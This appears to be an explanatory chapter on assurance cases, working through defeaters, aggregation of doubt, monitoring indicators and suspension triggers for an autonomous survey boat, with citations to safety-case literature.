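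A reviewer may begin with a vague doubt and sharpen it into a defeater, which is a specific challenge to a claim. The claim counts as unsupported until somebody resolves the defeater. If an investigation refutes the defeater, the claim stands, but if it confirms the defeater, the owner has to change the argument or the vessel, unless the flaw is small enough to accept as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025), which applies this approach to the misuse of AI in cyber attacks, states that a case has failed if it contains a significant doubt that nobody can remove or mitigate.

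The survey boat's head-on branch faces three defeaters. The first is that the tracking software is slower than the argument assumes. The boat needs a firm track before the other vessel is within 1,860 m. The owner allowed 10 seconds to confirm the track, but the software can take 20, and by then a 25-knot vessel first detected at the required 2,040 m could be only 1,680 m away. This is what *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) calls a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the claim itself is false. The owner answers it with the sensor trials, which recorded when each track became firm. In all 200 approaches this happened before the vessel was within 1,900 m, because the sensors had first detected it beyond 2,300 m. The owner corrects the required detection range to 2,220 m and keeps the defeater and its answer in the case for later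 readers with the same doubt.

Another defeater is that the recorded traffic omits craft that do not broadcast their positions. The owner used these records to show that other vessels turn into the boat's path too late in at most 1 head-on encounter in 10,000. This is an undermining defeater because it attacks the evidence. Two weeks of observations from shore show that most of the missing craft are slower than the boat, so it can outrun them. Fast open boats account for about 1 head-on encounter in 200, and nobody knows how often they turn too late. Even if they did so in 1 in 100 of those encounters, they would add 0.5 failures per 10,000 head-on encounters. The recorded vessels account for 0.4, so the total would stay below 1. The assessor accepts the remaining uncertainty as residual doubt.

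Bloomfield and Rushby would probably call this doubt "minor", meaning tolerable alone but not in quantity, because a second one of the same size would exceed the limit. They accept a group of minor doubts only if its total risk is manageable. They also accept "negligible" doubts, which would not matter even in large numbers.

The claim fails because of the third defeater. The owner met the allowance for late tracks by assuming that the radar and the camera fail independently. The objection that they do not is an undercutting defeater, because each sensor's miss rate can be right and the conclusion still wrong. Joint trials show that rough water affects both sensors, so they miss the same vessel in 13 out of 10,000 encounters, which exceeds the allowance of 10 for the entire branch. Improving the planner cannot fix this, but the owner can add a different kind of sensor or lower the wave limit.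 In the calmer water alone, both sensors miss the same vessel in about 1 encounter in 10,000, so a claim with a smaller envelope could hold.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the rationale, underlying assumption and severity of each defeater (a doubt about the case), especially when someone dismisses it. For the fast open boats, the assumption is that they still account for 1 in 200 encounters. If a marina opens nearby, that share could rise, and the assessor can tell from the record which defeater to reopen.

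Some authors report the number of resolved defeaters next to the total, such as 48 out of 50. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, point out that the method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The two unresolved defeaters might be trivial, or one might be the sensors' shared weakness. An owner could also raise the score by inventing easy defeaters and refuting them.

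### How doubt adds up

Resolving the defeaters does not make the assessor certain. Suppose the top claim needs all five of its sub-claims and the assessor has 1% doubt about each. The doubt about the top claim can then be as large as the sum:

1% + 1% + 1% + 1% + 1% = 5%.

If the five doubts are independent, the total is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If they all come from one cause, such as a faulty clock in the data logger, it could be as low as 1%.

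This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which six sub-claims, each tested at 95% confidence, gave 95% confidence in the branch. That figure describes how often an inadequate boat would pass the tests. The doubt here is the assessor's own estimate of how likely a sub-claim is to be false, and each extra sub-claim is one more that could be false.

Larger doubts about sub-claims can leave little or no confidence in a case's conclusion. Barrett and colleagues estimated 48%, 81% and 56% confidence in three sub-claims about taking a dangerous AI system offline within a week. Adding the doubts gives more than 100%, which leaves no confidence in the conclusion, and multiplying the confidences leaves 22%. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) think multiplication is right in this example because each step depends on the one before it. They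 no longer recommend either method for general use, because both give very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument and largely ignore why it has several sub-claims.

For instance, two sub-claims might support the same conclusion on different grounds. With 5% doubt about one and 10% about the other, the combined doubt is 0.5% if the grounds are independent. But if the assessor is 90% confident of that independence, the method gives 89.5% overall confidence, which is less than the 95% from the stronger sub-claim alone.

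All these percentages are judgements, because nobody can collect a thousand sub-claims like this one and count how many turn out to be false. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat confidence as a subjective probability, preferably one that several people have agreed on. They report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence and got implausible results from all of them. In one example, sub-claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten smaller sub-claims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole. They also calculate confidence only after an argument has passed a logical review. Their defence is fair, but an assessor should still ask why an owner has split one good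 result into ten sub-claims.

Rough figures can still show how much a doubt matters. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident in the case. If it is right, the boat fails in 1 in 1,000 encounters, and if it is wrong, perhaps in 1 in 50. The expected failure rate is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00195,

or about 1 in 500. The 5% doubt contributes slightly more than half of it. According to Barrett and colleagues, Assurance 2.0 leaves it to practitioners to propose thresholds, so the owner and assessor should agree on a tolerable level of doubt before either sees the result.

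### Faults to look for

A case may rely on compliance with a development process as proof of how the vessel behaves. A certificate can show that the planner's developers reviewed their code and traced every requirement to a test. These practices make mistakes less likely, but a vessel that turns too late could have the same certificate.

Developers may also choose their own tests, a problem the assessor can reduce by drawing encounters at random from the envelope after the owner has frozen the software. The scoring method also matters. In an invented example by Bloomfield and Rushby, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time, partly because the method of judging the results is unreliable. Requiring a specification that engineers can readily test lowers the figure to 13%. The assessor should therefore examine the program that scores the survey boat's simulated runs as closely as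 the planner.

Some assumptions have no monitor. The case assumes that no more than four vessels are nearby, but if the boat counts only vessels that its radar detects, it will not record a breach when the radar misses a fifth vessel with a wooden hull. The assessor should check that every assumption has a measurement, a person who reads it and a response. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), Hawkins and Ryan Conmy work this way, systematically challenging a safety case to find out what it needs to monitor.

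Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, makes all these faults harder to notice. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. One countermeasure is to start from the claim "the boat is unsafe" and try to refute every reason for believing it. Someone other than the boat's designers should supply the reasons.

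### Criticism and replies

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists four published criticisms of safety cases: they are subject to bias, their authors get too little guidance on building effective arguments, they depend on the regulatory culture around them, and they deal poorly with uncertainty.

Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, raised a more fundamental objection in a 2014 message to a system-safety mailing list. She worried that industries were adopting goal-based approaches without the engineering techniques to determine whether a system meets the goals, and added that review cannot solve the problem when the analysis methods are inadequate. The survey boat's learned detector has this problem. An assessor may notice that nobody knows how it responds to unfamiliar objects, but will still have no method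 for finding out. The owner can only narrow the claim or make the boat depend less on the detector.

Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies to a paper by Leveson that some readers took as a serious blow to advocates of safety cases in the offshore oil and gas industry. He finds its boldest statement unsubstantiated and at odds with published data, for example from the North Sea, but considers its reminders about the limits of safety cases useful. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the criticism that developers only write safety cases at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They also note that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work or are worth the cost. Neither critics nor advocates can therefore settle the argument by pointing to accidents that safety cases did or did not prevent.

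Supporters also disagree about the remedy. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that a case written only to meet a documentation requirement becomes "shelf-ware", and argues that better practice does not need more notations and tools. Assurance 2.0, by contrast, comes with both. For a single survey boat, a plain list of defeaters that the engineers argue about every week would probably do more good than a new diagramming tool.

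### What a change invalidates

Suppose the planner's supplier releases an update days after the assessor accepts the case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that any update, retraining or new data may alter the risks and invalidate existing evidence. The owner has to trace the change to every result that depends on the affected part. A modular argument makes this easier. Cârlan and Gallina call for modular arguments in their survey of the field, according to *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025).

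| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | Evidence that probably still applies | Work before the boat runs unsupervised again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner update | Simulated encounters, replays, most of the count of clean encounters at sea | Sensor trials, turning trials | Rerun the simulations and replays; repeat the staged encounters |
| Retrained detector | Detection results, joint radar and camera trials, simulations that used the old detector's errors | Turning trials, review of the planner's rules | Test on unseen pictures; repeat the hardest approaches at sea |
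| New camera or radar | Sensor trials, fault tests for that sensor, results that depend on its pictures | Turning trials, simulations that gave the planner perfect tracks | Collect new data; repeat the sensor and fault tests |
| New route | Traffic records, link dropout records, choice of fallback states | Replays, bench tests, turning trials in similar waves | Record the new traffic; repeat the hazard analysis |

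The effects of a change can spread further than the table shows. If a retrained detector takes a second longer to report a vessel, the unchanged planner has a second less to act. The surroundings can change too. A new wind farm beside the existing route, for example, might close off the water the boat was supposed to turn into. Twomey argues that hazard identification has to continue throughout a system's life.

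Regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to find out whether a change has broken something, are the obvious first check. The owner can replay 200 recorded encounters and examine every one in which the new planner gives a different order from the old one. A replay is valid only until the orders differ, because the recorded sensor data came from a boat that followed the old planner's order. The rest of the encounter has to run in the simulator.

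A retrained detector might find 97% of all vessels, up from 96%, but only 82% of wooden yachts, down from 90%, so the owner should compare versions separately for each type of target and sea state. Some of the tests should remain hidden from the developers, as with the detector's verification pictures. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* adds that evidence needs timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions, and that the case should cover the controls for returning to an old version. Returning to an old planner is safe only if it still works with the current detector.

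### Indicators and suspension

Once the boat is back in service, the owner can monitor the case through safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. The owner and the regulator should agree in advance which results would require suspending approval for unsupervised running, because after a near miss in the middle of the survey season, the owner has a strong incentive to dismiss it as a one-off.

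| Indicator | Part of the case it tests | Trigger for suspension (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope exits | The boat recognises its limits | One exit without an alert |
| Late alerts to the operator | At most 1% come too late | Four in 100 alerts |
| Operator interventions | The boat keeps its distance without help | None for needless ones; each necessary one counts as a pass closer than 500 m |
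| Near misses (passes closer than 500 m) | At most 1 in 1,000 encounters | Three in a block of 400 encounters |
| Vessels that only the shore radar detected | At most 4 in 10,000 encounters | Two in 400 sampled encounters |

The near-miss trigger is a compromise between suspending a boat needlessly and missing a decline in its performance. A boat that only just meets its claim averages 0.4 near misses in a block of 400 encounters, or 20 working days, and has a 0.8% chance of reaching the trigger of three. Over a working year, it has about a 6% chance of a needless suspension. A boat ten times worse has a 76% chance of reaching the trigger in any one block. The owner should also watch for smaller changes, such as a fall in the usual passing distance from 620 to 570 m, because they may reveal a problem before any encounter fails.

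Researchers have proposed feeding such results back into the argument automatically. Denney and colleagues introduced the idea of a dynamic safety case, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* uses indicators to update the confidence in a claim. In its usual form, subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r good results and s bad ones, these are

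r/(r + s + 2), s/(r + s + 2) and 2/(r + s + 2).

If the survey boat gives 96 alerts in time and 2 late, belief is 0.96, and disbelief and uncertainty are 0.02 each. With no alerts at all, uncertainty is 1, so a month without alerts is not counted as good performance. But the formula weights old and new results equally, so a long good record can hide a recent decline unless the owner discards old data.

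*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* describes how some researchers go further and have software modify the argument itself when it detects a hazard. It would be sensible to let software only reduce the survey boat's freedom. A program could return the boat to supervised running within seconds, but a person would have to approve any wider operating envelope.

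A collision, a fallback that fails when needed, or software that does not match the version in the case should suspend approval immediately. A broken data logger should too, because the other triggers depend on it. The boat need not stay in harbour during a suspension. Barker and colleagues recommend widening an autonomous vessel's envelope gradually, and the owner can reverse those steps, returning first to supervised running and then, if necessary, to remote control. Before approval resumes, the engineers have to find the cause, enter it in the case as a defeater and show the assessor that their remedy works. If they cannot find the cause, they cannot tell which sub-claim has failed, so someone has to keep supervising the boat.
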